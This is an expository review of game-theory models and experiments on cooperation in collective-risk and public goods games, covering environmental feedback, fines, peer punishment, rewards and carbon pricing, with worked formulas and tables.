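| State | Cooperators | Risk | Cost | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal defection | 0% | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Cooperation at high cost | 75% | 0.87 | 0.3 | 1.58 |
| Cooperation at low cost | 75% | 0.29 | 0.1 | 1.86 |

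The two cooperative states have the same share of cooperators because the risk stays constant only when that share is μ₁/(μ₁ + μ₂), or 75%. About 89% of groups reach the target in both states. The states differ in risk because people keep contributing only if they at least break even, so if contributing costs three times as much, the risk has to be three times as high. Other parameter values leave only one cooperative state, or none.

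The stability test showed that universal defection at maximum risk and cost is stable for all parameter values. Near that state, the share of cooperators shrinks at rate α, the gap between the risk and 1 shrinks at rate μ₁, and the gap between the cost and its maximum shrinks at rate (α − β)(θ₁ + θ₃). All three rates are positive, so any small disturbance dies out. The benefit of contributing doesn't affect these rates, because even when 1% of players cooperate, a player is pivotal only about three times in ten million.

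The feedback through cost can make escape harder than it was before the environment worsened. With risk fixed at 0.5 and cost at 0.1, the tipping point in these groups is 30% cooperators. Raising the risk to 1 lowers it to 24%, but also raising the cost to 0.3 brings it to 36%. In a variant of the model where higher spending by cooperators also reduces the risk, risk and cost can keep oscillating while nobody contributes. Unlike in the 2016 model, these oscillations then have no effect on behaviour.

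The two models give different results for universal defection because they differ in what one person can achieve. In Weitz and colleagues' example, a lone cooperator gains directly once the resource is depleted. In the collective-risk game with M above 1, a lone cooperator fails to prevent the disaster and loses c, however high the risk. If one cooperator were enough to prevent it, rising risk would end universal defection in this game too. With b = 2 and a cost of 0.3, a lone cooperator would gain once the risk passed 15%.

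### A more hopeful result with rich and poor countries

Pacheco and Santos reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality*. They model 200 countries, 40 rich and 160 poor, playing in groups of six. A rich country has four times the endowment of a poor one and contributes four times as much. The risk falls as more groups reach the target. In the very long run, the population spends most of its time around a state in which 83% of rich countries and 78% of poor ones contribute, and an average of 84% of groups succeed.

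This is consistent with the stability of universal defection in the other models. A lone contributor still fails in Pacheco and Santos's model, but a rich country needs only one partner, rich or poor, for its group to reach the target. When the risk is close to 1, a rich country breaks even by contributing once about four of the 200 countries already contribute. Chance can easily take the population past such a low barrier, as in the earlier simulations of small populations. The same mechanism would take much longer where a group needs several large contributors.

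Groups succeeded less often when rich countries' sense of risk dropped steeply as groups began to succeed, while the same change among poor countries made little difference. Pacheco and Santos say the risk is usually low, below 10%. However, their formula sets the risk at the square root of the share of groups that fail, so it would be about 40% when 84% of groups succeed. Their claim that feedback can sustain cooperation at low risk therefore needs checking.

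If rich countries copy only rich ones and poor countries copy only poor ones, rich countries still contribute, but only about a quarter of the poor ones do. Making 10% of the poor countries contribute unconditionally raises the number of poor contributors from about 40 to about 135. In this model, a few committed countries can greatly increase the number of contributors when most rich countries already cooperate.

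### Telling people about the state of the environment

Feedback can work without anyone measuring the environment, because people who copy their most successful neighbours respond only to payoffs. But damage often arrives late and irregularly. A government or research institute could instead publish the state of the resource, which is a different intervention from letting the resource deteriorate.

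In the Weitz game, accurate information would help when people overestimate the health of the resource. If n is really 0.4 but people who calculate their best choice believe it is 0.8, they will defect even though any one of them would gain by cooperating alone. But news that the resource has recovered gives cooperators a reason to stop cooperating. Maria Kleshnina and colleagues found both effects in 2023, in repeated games where the players' choices change the state of the environment. Cooperation needed precise information about that state in some games but was most common without any in others.

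In the collective-risk game, information about the risk can't make it worthwhile to be the first contributor, but it can help a population that already has some cooperators. In groups of six that need three contributors, a population with 15% cooperators is below the tipping point if people believe the risk is 0.5, and above it if they learn that the risk is 1. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment showed that information about where the threshold lies matters more than information about the risk.

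According to Pacheco and Santos, experiments also suggest that when players can see their group's progress throughout a collective-risk game, poor results lead them to contribute more in later rounds, and good results often lead them to contribute less near the end.

Some people wait for damage before acting, even when they have better information. Ghidoni, Calzolari and Casari (2017) ran a laboratory experiment on climate change in which damage might not match emissions, as happens when damage is delayed and partly random. Some participants responded to total emissions. Others responded to the damage that had occurred, even when they could see the emissions. For these people, a run of years without a disaster would be a reason to relax, regardless of emissions.

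### After floods and heatwaves

Many studies have found that people who have lived through extreme weather report more environmentally friendly behaviour. Milinski and Innocenti (2026), in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, summarise the objections to this evidence. Most of the studies compare different people at one point in time, so they can't show that the weather caused the behaviour. They also rely on what people say they do.

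Panel studies, which follow the same people over time, are better suited to the question. Milinski and Innocenti cite two from 2023 on floods and heatwaves in the UK, by Lohmann and Kontoleon and by Rüttenauer. In both, people who experienced these events became more likely to believe in climate change but did not change their behaviour.

The collective-risk game predicts this result for self-interested people. A flood may convince a household that the risk is higher than it thought, but the household's own emissions have almost no effect on whether another flood comes. Habit or a lack of money after the flood would explain the result equally well. The studies also measured individual behaviour, so they don't show whether floods make voters or governments more willing to adopt climate policies, which matters more than what any one household does.

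### Repeated damage in the laboratory

Milinski and Innocenti ran an experiment with 540 students at the University of Nottingham in early 2023 to isolate the effect of damage on behaviour. The rules were nearly the same as in the 2008 game at a 90% risk, but with pounds instead of euros. Six players with £40 each had ten rounds to collect £120.

The experiment had 90 groups, 30 in each of three treatments. The control groups faced only the final loss. The other groups also had to collect £24 by round 2, £48 by round 4, £72 by round 6 and £96 by round 8, which is the pace needed to reach £120. Whenever a group missed a target, every member lost money, whatever they had contributed. In one of these two treatments the loss was always £1, while in the other it rose from £1 to £4, £8 and £16. Meeting the targets cost nothing extra, because the money counted toward the final £120.

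| Intermediate losses | Groups that missed no target | One | Two | Three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (£1) | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Rising (£1 to £16) | 12 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Contributions rose shortly before some of the deadlines and then fell back. The groups with intermediate losses reached the final target about as often as the control groups did, and at least nine out of 30 control groups failed. The four groups in the rising-loss treatment that missed both of the last two intermediate targets all failed to reach £120.

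The sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. If 21 of the 30 control groups succeeded, 28 of 30 in another treatment would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. But the result is evidence against a large effect of repeated damage, and the structure of the game also gives little reason to expect one. An intermediate loss falls on contributors and free riders alike, so a player who pays £2 more avoids it only if that £2 takes the group to its target. Once the loss has happened, it gives nobody a new reason to contribute.

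Milinski and Innocenti attribute the result to the mix of players in each group. They call players who gave at least £20 in total "fair players" and those who gave less "extortioners", reasoning that holding back forces the others to cover the shortfall. Extortioners made up 65 of the 180 players in the control treatment, 65 in the constant-loss treatment and 60 in the rising-loss treatment. Groups with more extortioners were more likely to fail. One group with four extortioners succeeded because the other two players gave £28 and £40, which left the player who gave £40 with nothing.

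The similar numbers of extortioners across treatments suggest that the threat of losses didn't turn many free riders into contributors. But the term "extortioner" implies a motive that the data don't establish, because it covers anyone who gave £18, whether they were trying to exploit the group, had misjudged how much it needed, or had given up on it. First-round choices predicted total contributions only moderately well, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61, so many players changed course.

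The Max Planck Society's *'Extortionate' free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) says that such players account for around 40% of participants in this and other studies and very likely exist in similar proportions in real life. The figure in this experiment was 35%, which depends on setting the cut-off at exactly the fair share. Students playing for £40 are also weak evidence about governments or cruise passengers, which the paper gives as examples. These groups, like those in the earlier experiments, started with plenty of contributors, which is an easier case than universal defection.

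Milinski and Innocenti suggest policies that link individual effort to collective action, such as a global carbon tax. A tax would charge people for their own emissions, whereas the losses in the experiment were no larger for free riders than for anyone else.

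## Punishing defectors

A fine that only defectors pay can make universal defection unstable because it lowers the payoff from defecting relative to cooperating. A loss that everyone shares leaves that difference unchanged. It also matters who imposes the fine, because a government can start fining people right away, whereas neighbours must first agree on which of them will do it.

### Fines from an outside authority

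In the laboratory game with groups of six, where the organiser triples each 10-token contribution, a contributor ends up 5 tokens worse off than by keeping the money, whatever the others do. Suppose an authority takes an expected fine of F tokens from every defector. The payoff difference becomes

f_C − f_D = F − 5

at every share of cooperators. If F is above 5, the first contributor gains, universal defection is unstable and cooperation spreads to everyone. If F is 4.9, the share of cooperators still falls from any starting point, only much more slowly. In the linear game a fixed fine either solves the whole problem or none of it.

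The expected fine is the size of the fine times the chance of paying it. In a group where nobody contributes, each player has only 10 tokens to lose, so the authority has to catch more than half of the players.

In a collective-risk game, a fine F on defectors lowers the net cost of contributing from c to c − F, so even a small fine lowers the tipping point. For example, in groups of six that need three cooperators, with b = 1, c = 0.1 and a risk of one half, a fine of 0.05 moves the tipping point from 20% cooperators to 12%. A fine above 0.1 makes universal defection unstable.

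All this assumes that the authority can fine any number of defectors. Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues, in *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, model an authority with a limited capacity, which splits a fixed total of fines among the defectors in each group. In the 10-token game, let the total be B tokens per group member, or 6B per group. If all six defect, each loses B. A lone defector among five contributors loses the full 6B. With a share x of cooperators in the population, a defector's expected fine is

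B(1 + x + x² + x³ + x⁴ + x⁵)

and contributing pays when this is above 5.

| Fines per group member (B) | Result |
|---|---|
| below 0.83 | Universal defection is the only stable state |
| 1 | Tipping point at 93% cooperators |
| 2.5 | Tipping point at 51% |
| 4 | Tipping point at 20% |
| above 5 | Universal defection is unstable |

Sasaki and colleagues find the same three ranges in general. Small fines have no effect, intermediate fines leave both universal defection and universal cooperation stable, and large fines end universal defection. The pattern also holds if the authority punishes only one defector, as when a navy beat the slowest sailor, because each defector is less likely to be the one punished when there are more of them.

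So the authority needs more than 5 tokens per person to start cooperation but only 0.83 to keep it going. If its budget is between those amounts, it would probably do better to spend it all on fines in one district until people there contribute, and then move to the next, than to spread it evenly across districts.

### When the players do the punishing

Often there is no authority, as among sovereign countries or on a private road, but players can punish each other. Economists call this peer punishment. Suppose a punisher contributes 10 tokens like any cooperator, then pays 1 token per defector in the group to take 3 tokens from each.

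Let x now be the share of punishers in the population, with everyone else defecting. Of a player's five companions, 5x are punishers on average and 5(1 − x) are defectors. A punisher loses 5 tokens by contributing and 5(1 − x) by punishing, while a defector loses 15x in fines. The difference in payoff is

f_P − f_D = −5 − 5(1 − x) + 15x = −10 + 20x

Punishers therefore spread only if they already make up more than half the population. A lone punisher loses 10 tokens and ends up with none, while a lone cooperator who doesn't punish loses 5. The five defectors in the punisher's group end up with 12 tokens each, and defectors in other groups have 10.

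Heavier fines lower the tipping point but don't make universal defection unstable. If punishing costs γ tokens per target and takes β from the target, the tipping point is (1 + γ)/(β + γ). With γ = 1, raising β from 3 to 6 lowers it from 50% to 29%, and raising β to 30 lowers it to about 6%. But a lone punisher has nobody to share the work with and still loses 10 tokens, however large β is. Universal defection stays stable in the collective-risk game for much the same reason, however certain the catastrophe.

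The result changes if the group plays for many rounds and defectors respond to fines by contributing. A 3-token fine is too small to change a defector's behavior, because contributing costs 5 tokens. With a 6-token fine, a lone punisher could get all five defectors to contribute after fining them for one round, and then everyone in the group would earn 30 tokens a round. Boyd et al. (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, call this the "Lone Ranger" condition. It is easiest to meet in a small group, because a lone punisher in a group of 20 has to fine 19 people, and fine them again whenever they stop contributing.

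### Second-order free riding

Punishment that works is itself a shared good, because everyone in the group gains when a defector starts to contribute, including members who left the fining to others. Second-order free riding means contributing to the original shared good but leaving others to pay for the punishment.

A second-order free rider saves 1 token for each defector in the group and otherwise earns the same as a punisher, so punishers never do better. When there are no defectors, the two earn the same and their shares change only by chance. Let w be the share of punishers in a population where everyone contributes. A newcomer who defects saves 5 tokens and expects to lose 15w tokens in fines, so defecting becomes profitable again once w drifts below one third. Punishers then spend tokens on punishment and earn less than both second-order free riders and defectors, and the population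 returns to universal defection.

Punishers could also fine members who don't punish. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, note that any norm, good or bad, is stable once established if it includes a rule to punish deviants. But when everyone contributes, nobody can tell a punisher from a second-order free rider, because there is no one to punish. Somebody also still has to pay for fining those who don't punish.

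All of this concerns keeping punishment going once it exists. For a population to leave universal defection through punishment, the first punishers have to survive. Theorists have proposed three ways they could.

### Letting people stay out

Hauert and colleagues add the option of not taking part. Non-participants neither contribute nor share in the benefits, and earn a fixed income elsewhere. That income must be higher than what each person gets when everyone defects and lower than what each gets when everyone contributes, so between 10 and 30 tokens in the 10-token game.

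Suppose people who stay out receive 12 tokens. In a population of defectors, staying out pays better than taking part, so people leave until most groups have only a few participants. The dilemma disappears in groups smaller than m, the factor by which contributions are multiplied, because contributors get back more than they put in. With two participants and m = 3, a contribution of 10 tokens returns 15 to the contributor. Contributors therefore do better than defectors and non-participants, and cooperation spreads. As it does, groups grow, defecting pays again, and the cycle restarts.

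This cycle repeatedly makes defectors so rare that punishing them barely lowers a punisher's payoff. Punishers can then become common by chance, and once common they keep defectors out for a long time. Hauert and colleagues calculated how much time a population of 100 spends in each state when people meet in groups of five and rarely try new strategies.

| Population consists almost entirely of | Punishment, participation optional | Punishment, participation compulsory | No punishment, participation optional |
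|---|---|---|---|
| Punishers | 72% | 0% | – |
| Cooperators who don't punish | 14% | 0% | 39% |
| Defectors | 5% | 100% | 13% |
| Non-participants | 9% | – | 48% |

When punishers also fined people for staying out, the share of time that punishers prevailed fell from 72% to 40%, because the fines blocked the route by which punishment gets started.

Boyd and Mathew (2007) point out that punishers can't establish themselves unless three conditions hold. The group must be able to exclude non-participants from the benefit. Cattle raiders can do this by keeping the cows they steal, but defenders of a village can't. Staying out must leave people better off than taking part in a failed venture. And two contributors must be able to produce as much per head as a large group, which isn't true of warfare, irrigation works or roads. The gravel road fails at least the first and last conditions. Climate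 policy also fails the first, and Hauert and colleagues themselves cite the climate as a public good that nobody can opt out of.

An outside authority also needs much smaller fines where people can stay out. In the model by Sasaki and colleagues, taking part costs a fee, so participants in an all-defector group do worse than people who stay out. Defectors leave, and cooperators can start again from small groups. The authority then needs only fines large enough to protect an already cooperative population, which are 1/N of those it needs when participation is compulsory.

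Hauert and colleagues cite an experiment, published in 2006 by Özgür Gürerk and others, that fits this picture. Players chose each round between a group with punishment and a group without. Most chose the group without punishment at first but switched after a few rounds, while contributions in the group they left collapsed. These players could leave a failing group for a better one, which a country facing climate change can't do.

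### Waiting for enough punishers

The lone punisher in the 10-token game fines five people with no prospect of changing their behavior. Boyd et al. think such lone punishment is unrealistic, because anthropologists describe people who gossip first, then punish together, and only when most of the group approves.

In their model, members of a group of 18 can signal that they are willing to punish, which slightly lowers their own payoff. Those who signal punish only if at least τ others have signalled too. Each punisher loses less when more people punish the same defector. With two punishers, each loses a quarter of what a lone punisher would, and with four, each loses a sixteenth. Groups stay together for 25 rounds on average.

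A lone punisher now loses only the cost of the signal, but that loss is enough to keep universal defection stable for every τ above zero if groups form at random. Punishers gain only in groups with exactly τ + 1 of them, where each is pivotal. This is the collective-risk game with M = τ + 1 and punishment in place of contributions, so it has the same tipping point and the same stable mixture above it.

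To remove the tipping point, Boyd et al. add a slight tendency for punishers to meet each other. They set relatedness within groups at 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging bands. Rare punishers then spread if the total benefit of a contribution is four times its cost and the threshold τ is between 1 and 3. They don't spread if the benefit is only twice the cost, or if τ is higher. With τ = 3, groups get about two thirds of the gains that higher thresholds could bring, although only a minority punish. Second-order free riders replace the defectors but don't undo this outcome, because if the number of punishers falls further, some groups are left one short of the threshold, where an extra punisher gains.

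The model doesn't let defectors punish anyone. A 2014 reply found that coordinated punishment doesn't spread when defectors can punish cooperators too (*Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators*). Similarly, David Rand and Martin Nowak found in 2011 that selection no longer favours cooperation in the optional game if people can also punish contributors.

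The conditional promise is the useful part of the model in practice. A household that says "I'll refuse to clear snow for non-payers if three others do the same" risks very little, whereas one that starts refusing on its own turns five households against it.

### Paying for punishment in advance

Members can also pay into a punishment fund before anyone decides whether to contribute to the public good, much as a county pays its sheriff before any crime occurs. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) calls this pool punishment and compares it with peer punishment.

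Members pay into the punishment fund even if nobody defects, so it is less efficient than peer punishment in a cooperative population. But everyone can see who hasn't paid, even when all members contribute to the shared good, so the fund can fine second-order free riders along with defectors.

The fund needs the power to fine second-order free riders. Without those fines, the population in the model spent two sevenths of its time in each of three states, made up mostly of cooperators, defectors or non-participants, and only one seventh made up mostly of people who paid into the fund. With the fines, people who paid into the fund predominated almost all the time. When peer and pool punishers competed, peer punishers won if second-order free riders went unpunished. If second-order free riders were punished, pool punishers won, but average income was lower. Later laboratory experiments found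 the same pattern.

But the fund doesn't solve the starting problem by itself. When participation was compulsory, defectors took over with either kind of punishment. Like the model by Hauert and colleagues, this one works only if people can stay out, and if staying out earns them less than members earn after paying for both the shared good and the fund.

In these models, unrelated people with no authority over them are unlikely to cooperate in a compulsory problem. But the models assume that people are purely self-interested, and real people often punish defectors even when they don't benefit from it.

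### What people do when they can punish

In a 2002 study, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 students play a public goods game in groups of four, which changed every round so that nobody met the same person twice. In half the rounds, players could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member. A self-interested player would never do so, because if the punished player then contributed more, only strangers in later rounds would benefit. Many players punished anyway, mostly targeting members who had contributed less than average. Contributions rose over the rounds when punishment was possible and fell when it was not.

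The sessions that started without punishment are the most relevant to escaping universal defection. Contributions had fallen for six rounds, and by the end more than half the players gave nothing. When punishment became available, contributions jumped in the very next round, before anyone had paid a fine. The players evidently expected that some of the others would punish at their own expense, and some did. A population with very few contributors can therefore include many willing punishers, rather than the lone punisher considered in the theory. It is less clear whether such people would remain after ten years of failure.

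Whether punishment leaves groups better off depends partly on how long the game lasts. In several early experiments, the fines and the fees for imposing them cost more than the extra contributions brought in. Gächter responded by running longer games with 207 people in groups of three, as Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* describes. Both groups and individuals earned more when punishment was possible, because the fines came early and the cooperation lasted.

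### Punishing the contributors

People also punish members who contributed as much as they did or more, which researchers call antisocial punishment. In a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran the same repeated game in 16 cities around the world. According to *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies* (Weber, Beranek and colleagues, 2021), people everywhere punished free riders to a similar degree, but antisocial punishment was largely absent in the British and American groups and substantial in the Turkish and Arabic-speaking ones. Cooperation was higher where antisocial punishment was rarer.

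Antisocial punishment can raise the tipping point in the 10-token game. Suppose each defector also pays 1 token to take 1 token from each punisher in the group. Punishers lose a further 5(1 − x) and defectors pay a further 5x, so a punisher's payoff minus a defector's becomes −15 + 30x. The tipping point stays at 50%, but a lone punisher loses 15 tokens instead of 10. If defectors take 3 tokens for each token they pay, as punishers do, a lone punisher loses 25 and the tipping point rises to 62.5%.

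Weak retaliation therefore only adds to the first punisher's loss, while retaliation as forceful as the original fine also makes punishment harder to establish.

Revenge may explain much of antisocial punishment, because players in a repeated game can retaliate against whoever they think fined them. Weber and colleagues removed that possibility by having people in the US, the UK, Morocco and Turkey play only once. Antisocial punishment then differed little between the countries. Americans and Britons still contributed more, mostly because they expected more of others. They were also more likely to expect fines for free riding, and a fine can deter only people who expect it.

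*Punishment strategies across societies* (2021) reanalyses the data from the 16 cities together with an Israeli experiment. It finds that punishment worked mainly by getting contributors to give more, and that little of the gain came from deterring free riders. The share of a group's punishers who contributed and punished free riders strongly predicted the group's success. If that is right, punishment would be less effective in a population where hardly anyone contributes.

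### Fines in a collective-risk game

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Deterrence through punishment can resolve collective risk dilemmas in carbon emission games*, avoided second-order free riding by making punishment automatic. Players in groups of two, five or ten started with 20 units each and gave 0, 1 or 2 units in each of ten rounds. If a group gave less than 10 units per member in total, its members lost their remaining units with a probability of one half. Anyone who gave nothing in a round paid a 3-unit fine with a set probability, and the whole group shared the 1-unit cost of imposing it.

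Giving nothing saves 1 unit, so in a group of five the fine should start to deter people when its probability passes about 31%. Jiang and colleagues calculate this threshold differently and get about 16%. Players hardly responded, however, until the probability reached 80%. Below that, they contributed something in only about 70% of cases. When the fine was certain, every group of ten reached its target. Without fines, members of groups of that size had given an average of only 4 units each.

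Jiang and colleagues attribute the weak response to people underestimating the risk of a fine. Players who had just given nothing were asked whether they expected to be fined, and they said yes less often than the true odds warranted. But only players who had chosen to take the risk were asked, and they were probably the most optimistic. Near-certain fines also discouraged the most generous players, so most groups succeeded because nearly everyone gave exactly the fair share.

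### Punishment in 360 versions of the game

Each of these experiments varied one or two things and held the rest constant, so nobody could tell which differences mattered most. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the linear game at once. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played 1 to 30 rounds, and only some could chat. Players could contribute any amount in some games and all or nothing in others. The money started either in players' own accounts or in the common fund. Punishing cost 1 to 4 coins per unit, and its impact also varied. *Science* published the study in 2026.

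The study included 7,100 people and 360 versions of the game, half with punishment and half without. The first wave, of 320 versions mostly played once each, was used to find patterns. The second wave tested those patterns on 40 new versions, each played by 8 to 12 groups.

Alsobay and colleagues compare different games using what they call normalised efficiency, a scale of group earnings where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything.

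| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Normalised efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Normalised efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment raised contributions but lowered earnings on average. If fines and fees cost nothing, contributions of 80% would give an efficiency of about 0.8, so in the first wave punishment used up roughly 0.17 of the possible gain, while the higher contributions recovered only 0.07. The loss was smaller in the second wave and could just about be due to chance.

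The effect of punishment on efficiency varied widely between games. In the first wave, punishment cut efficiency from 0.78 to 0.44 in the worst set of games, a fall of 44%, and raised it from 0.56 to 0.80 in the best, a gain of 43%. In the second wave, the range was from a 44% fall to a 29% gain. These extremes overstate how much the game itself matters, because the best and worst of 20 noisy estimates are partly due to chance. By the study's own measure, real differences between games account for a little over a third of the variation, so whether punishment works still depends partly on the game.

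Alsobay and colleagues then trained a statistical model on the first wave and used it to predict earnings under punishment in the second, based on each game's rules and how groups did without punishment. The model explained 53% of the variation. The average forecast of 53 social scientists explained 2%, and the average forecast of 500 laypeople explained 5%. None of the 553 people outpredicted the model.

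Communication mattered most. When Alsobay and colleagues scrambled the information on whether players could chat, the model's error rose by 60%, compared with 18% for where the money started and 11.5% for the number of rounds. Punishment worked better in groups that could talk, probably because players could agree on what they expected of each other and whom to fine. Longer games helped only if players could communicate, so the benefit Gächter found in long games may not carry over to groups that can't talk. Starting the money in the common fund made punishment more effective when players could withdraw any amount, but less effective when they had to withdraw all or nothing.

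The cost and severity of punishment made almost no difference to the predictions. This does not contradict the tipping-point formula (1 + γ)/(β + γ), which depends only on cost and severity, because the formula is about whether punishers can spread among defectors, and these groups contributed 73% of their money even without punishment. Alsobay and colleagues also acknowledge that their model may have overfitted on this point. The experiment is the best available evidence on whether adding punishment to a fairly cooperative group will make it richer, but it has little bearing on whether punishment can get contributions started.

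The researchers also warn against using the results as policy advice. MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) quotes one of them, Abdullah Almaatouq, on the "large gap" between such games and problems like vaccination or recycling. He suggests policymakers run the same kind of experiment in their own setting.

### Carbon prices

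A carbon price is the largest real example of a charge on defecting. A government makes firms pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, either through a tax or by requiring them to hold tradable permits. Suppose the price is $50. A firm that can avoid emitting a tonne for $30 saves $20 by doing so, even if no other firm cuts its emissions. For that tonne, the price is a fine above the threshold, so there is no tipping point to reach. If avoiding a tonne would cost $200, the firm does better to emit it and pay the $50.

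There is good evidence that firms respond to carbon prices. In 2024 Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues published a meta-analysis in *Nature Communications* that combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon pricing schemes. At least 17 of the schemes reduced emissions, by between 5% and 21%, or between 4% and 15% after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. Most of the prices were low. Also in 2024, Jonathan Colmer and colleagues compared French manufacturers inside and outside the European Union's permit market and estimated that it cut the regulated firms' emissions by 14–16%. They detected no fall in those firms' output and found no sign that the firms had moved emissions elsewhere.

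These evaluations compare emissions under a price with an estimate of what they would have been without one, so they don't test stability. A firm that cuts emissions only because of the price is still in the basin of universal defection in the game without the price, and might well go back to defecting if the price disappeared. The evaluations also don't show firms copying each other, which is how cooperation spreads in the models.

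The price also depends on a government willing to charge it. A state can impose the price on its firms, but no outside authority can impose it on countries. Adopting the price is therefore itself a contribution, and a country can free ride on others' adoption unless they penalise it, for instance through trade. The French result suggests that cutting the first 15% costs a country less than its government may fear, which is encouraging because a lower c brings the tipping point closer.

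## Rewarding cooperators, and when incentives can stop

No authority can fine a country for failing to cut its emissions, but countries can pay one another to make cuts, and a government can subsidise clean technology at home. Paying a cooperator 0.05 narrows the gap between cooperating and defecting by as much as fining a defector 0.05. However, the total cost of subsidies rises as cooperation spreads, from almost nothing when cooperators are rare to a lot when most people cooperate, while the work of fining defectors shrinks.

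### What a subsidy does to the tipping point

In groups of six that need three cooperators, with b = 1 and c = 0.1, cooperation can't last if the risk of disaster is below about 0.29. Suppose the risk is 0.25 and a government pays a subsidy s to every cooperator. Cooperating now costs 0.1 − s, so

f_C − f_D = 0.25 · 10x²(1 − x)³ − (0.1 − s)

A player's chance of being pivotal never exceeds 34.6%, so a contribution earns the contributor at most 0.0864 on average, which is 0.0136 less than it costs. A subsidy below 0.0136 only slows the decline of cooperation. A subsidy slightly above 0.0136 creates a tipping point and a cooperative equilibrium.

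| Subsidy | Tipping point | Cooperative equilibrium | Groups reaching the target there |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.0136 | none | none | – |
| 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 86% |
| 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 99% |
| above 0.1 | none, because universal defection is unstable | 1 | 100% |

A subsidy of 0.05 halves the cost of cooperating, which moves the tipping point to the same place as doubling the risk to 0.5 would. At the equilibrium with 63% cooperators, the subsidy costs about 0.03 per member of the population. The average payoff, excluding the subsidy and the taxes that fund it, rises from 0.75 to 0.90.

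But a government that offers 0.05 when nobody cooperates will persuade nobody, because a lone cooperator still loses 0.05. It has to offer more than 0.1 to attract the first cooperators, and can cut the offer to 0.05 once more than 20% of people cooperate.

### The same budget spent on rewards or on fines

Many institutions have a fixed budget and can't promise a set amount to everyone who qualifies. *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) compares ways of spending such a budget in the linear game. The institution has a fixed sum for each group and either shares it equally among the cooperators or uses it to fine the defectors equally.

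In the 10-token game with a budget of B tokens per group member, if nobody cooperates, fines cost each defector B, while a lone cooperator would collect the group's entire budget of 6B in rewards. Contributing costs a player 5 tokens, so rewards make universal defection unstable when B is above 0.83, and fines do so only when B is above 5. In general, in a group of N players, fines need N times the budget that rewards do.

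With a share x of cooperators in the population, a cooperator's expected reward is

B(1 + y + y² + y³ + y⁴ + y⁵), where y = 1 − x

This is the formula for the expected fine with defectors in place of cooperators, so the two policies are mirror images.

| Budget per member (B) | Spent on fines | Spent on rewards |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.83 | Nobody contributes | Nobody contributes |
| 1 | Tipping point at 93% cooperators | Stable mixture with 7% cooperators |
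| 2.5 | Tipping point at 51% | Stable mixture with 49% |
| 4 | Tipping point at 20% | Stable mixture with 80% |
| above 5 | Everyone contributes | Everyone contributes |

Rewards get cooperation started, but each reward shrinks as more people qualify, so the population stops short of full cooperation. Fines are spread too thinly to matter when almost everyone defects, but are severe when only one member of a group does. Chen and colleagues give an example from the sociologist Pamela Oliver. An arts fund that needs donations from 5% of the public can print the donors' names in a programme, but it would be silly to try to punish the other 95%.

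Funding the budget through an equal tax on everyone doesn't change these results, because the tax lowers the payoffs of cooperators and defectors by the same amount.

### Rewards first, then fines

Chen and colleagues proved that the best policy is to spend the whole budget on rewards at first, then all of it on fines once there are enough cooperators. If a token has the same effect spent on either, the switch should come at 50% cooperators, whatever the budget or the multiplier m. If fines are more effective per token, the switch should come earlier.

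The incentive is weakest at the switching point, where either policy gives a cooperator an advantage of about 1.97B. A budget of B = 2.54 is therefore enough to move the 10-token game from no cooperators to universal cooperation. Rewards alone or fines alone would require a budget of 5.

Fines are also much cheaper once everyone contributes, because there is nobody left to fine, while rewards keep using up the whole budget. After a single defector appeared in a population of 10,000, restoring full cooperation cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much with rewards as with fines. Chen and colleagues also simulated players on a grid who met only their neighbours. The policy worked better when the institution switched each neighbourhood to fines based on cooperation there than when it based the switch on the population average.

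In the collective-risk game, a small budget can have a large effect because the game may already have a cooperative equilibrium or be close to having one. Suppose the risk is 0.25 and the institution can spend 0.02 per member on rewards, or 0.12 per group. A lone cooperator receives the whole 0.12, which is more than the 0.1 cost of cooperating.

| How the institution spends 0.02 per member | Is universal defection stable? | Where a population with very few cooperators ends up | Groups reaching the target there |
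|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | Yes, with a tipping point at 28% | No cooperators | 0% |
| Rewards | No | 57% cooperators | 77% |
| Rewards up to 50% cooperators, then fines | No | 64% cooperators | 87% |

The timing of the switch from rewards to fines matters. If the institution starts fining people when 20% of the population cooperates, rewards push cooperation up to 20% and fines push it back down, so it stays at 20% and only 10% of groups succeed. If the institution waits until 80% cooperate, cooperation levels off at 57% and the fines never start, but 77% of groups still succeed.

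*The carrot and the stick in climate action* describes a 2019 study that reached the same conclusion for finite populations. It added incentives to Santos and Pacheco's model of a small population and measured how many groups reached their target in the very long run. When groups needed few cooperators, rewards alone did almost as well as rewards followed by a well-timed switch to fines. Switching too late usually did less harm than switching too early, but when the risk was high, switching early did slightly less harm. When groups needed many cooperators and the risk was low, neither rewards nor fines worked well alone, and the institution had to combine them.

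The article concludes that climate policy should focus on designing good rewards, since punishing countries is hard. This is reasonable advice for getting started, but too optimistic for demanding targets, which also required fines in the study's own simulations.

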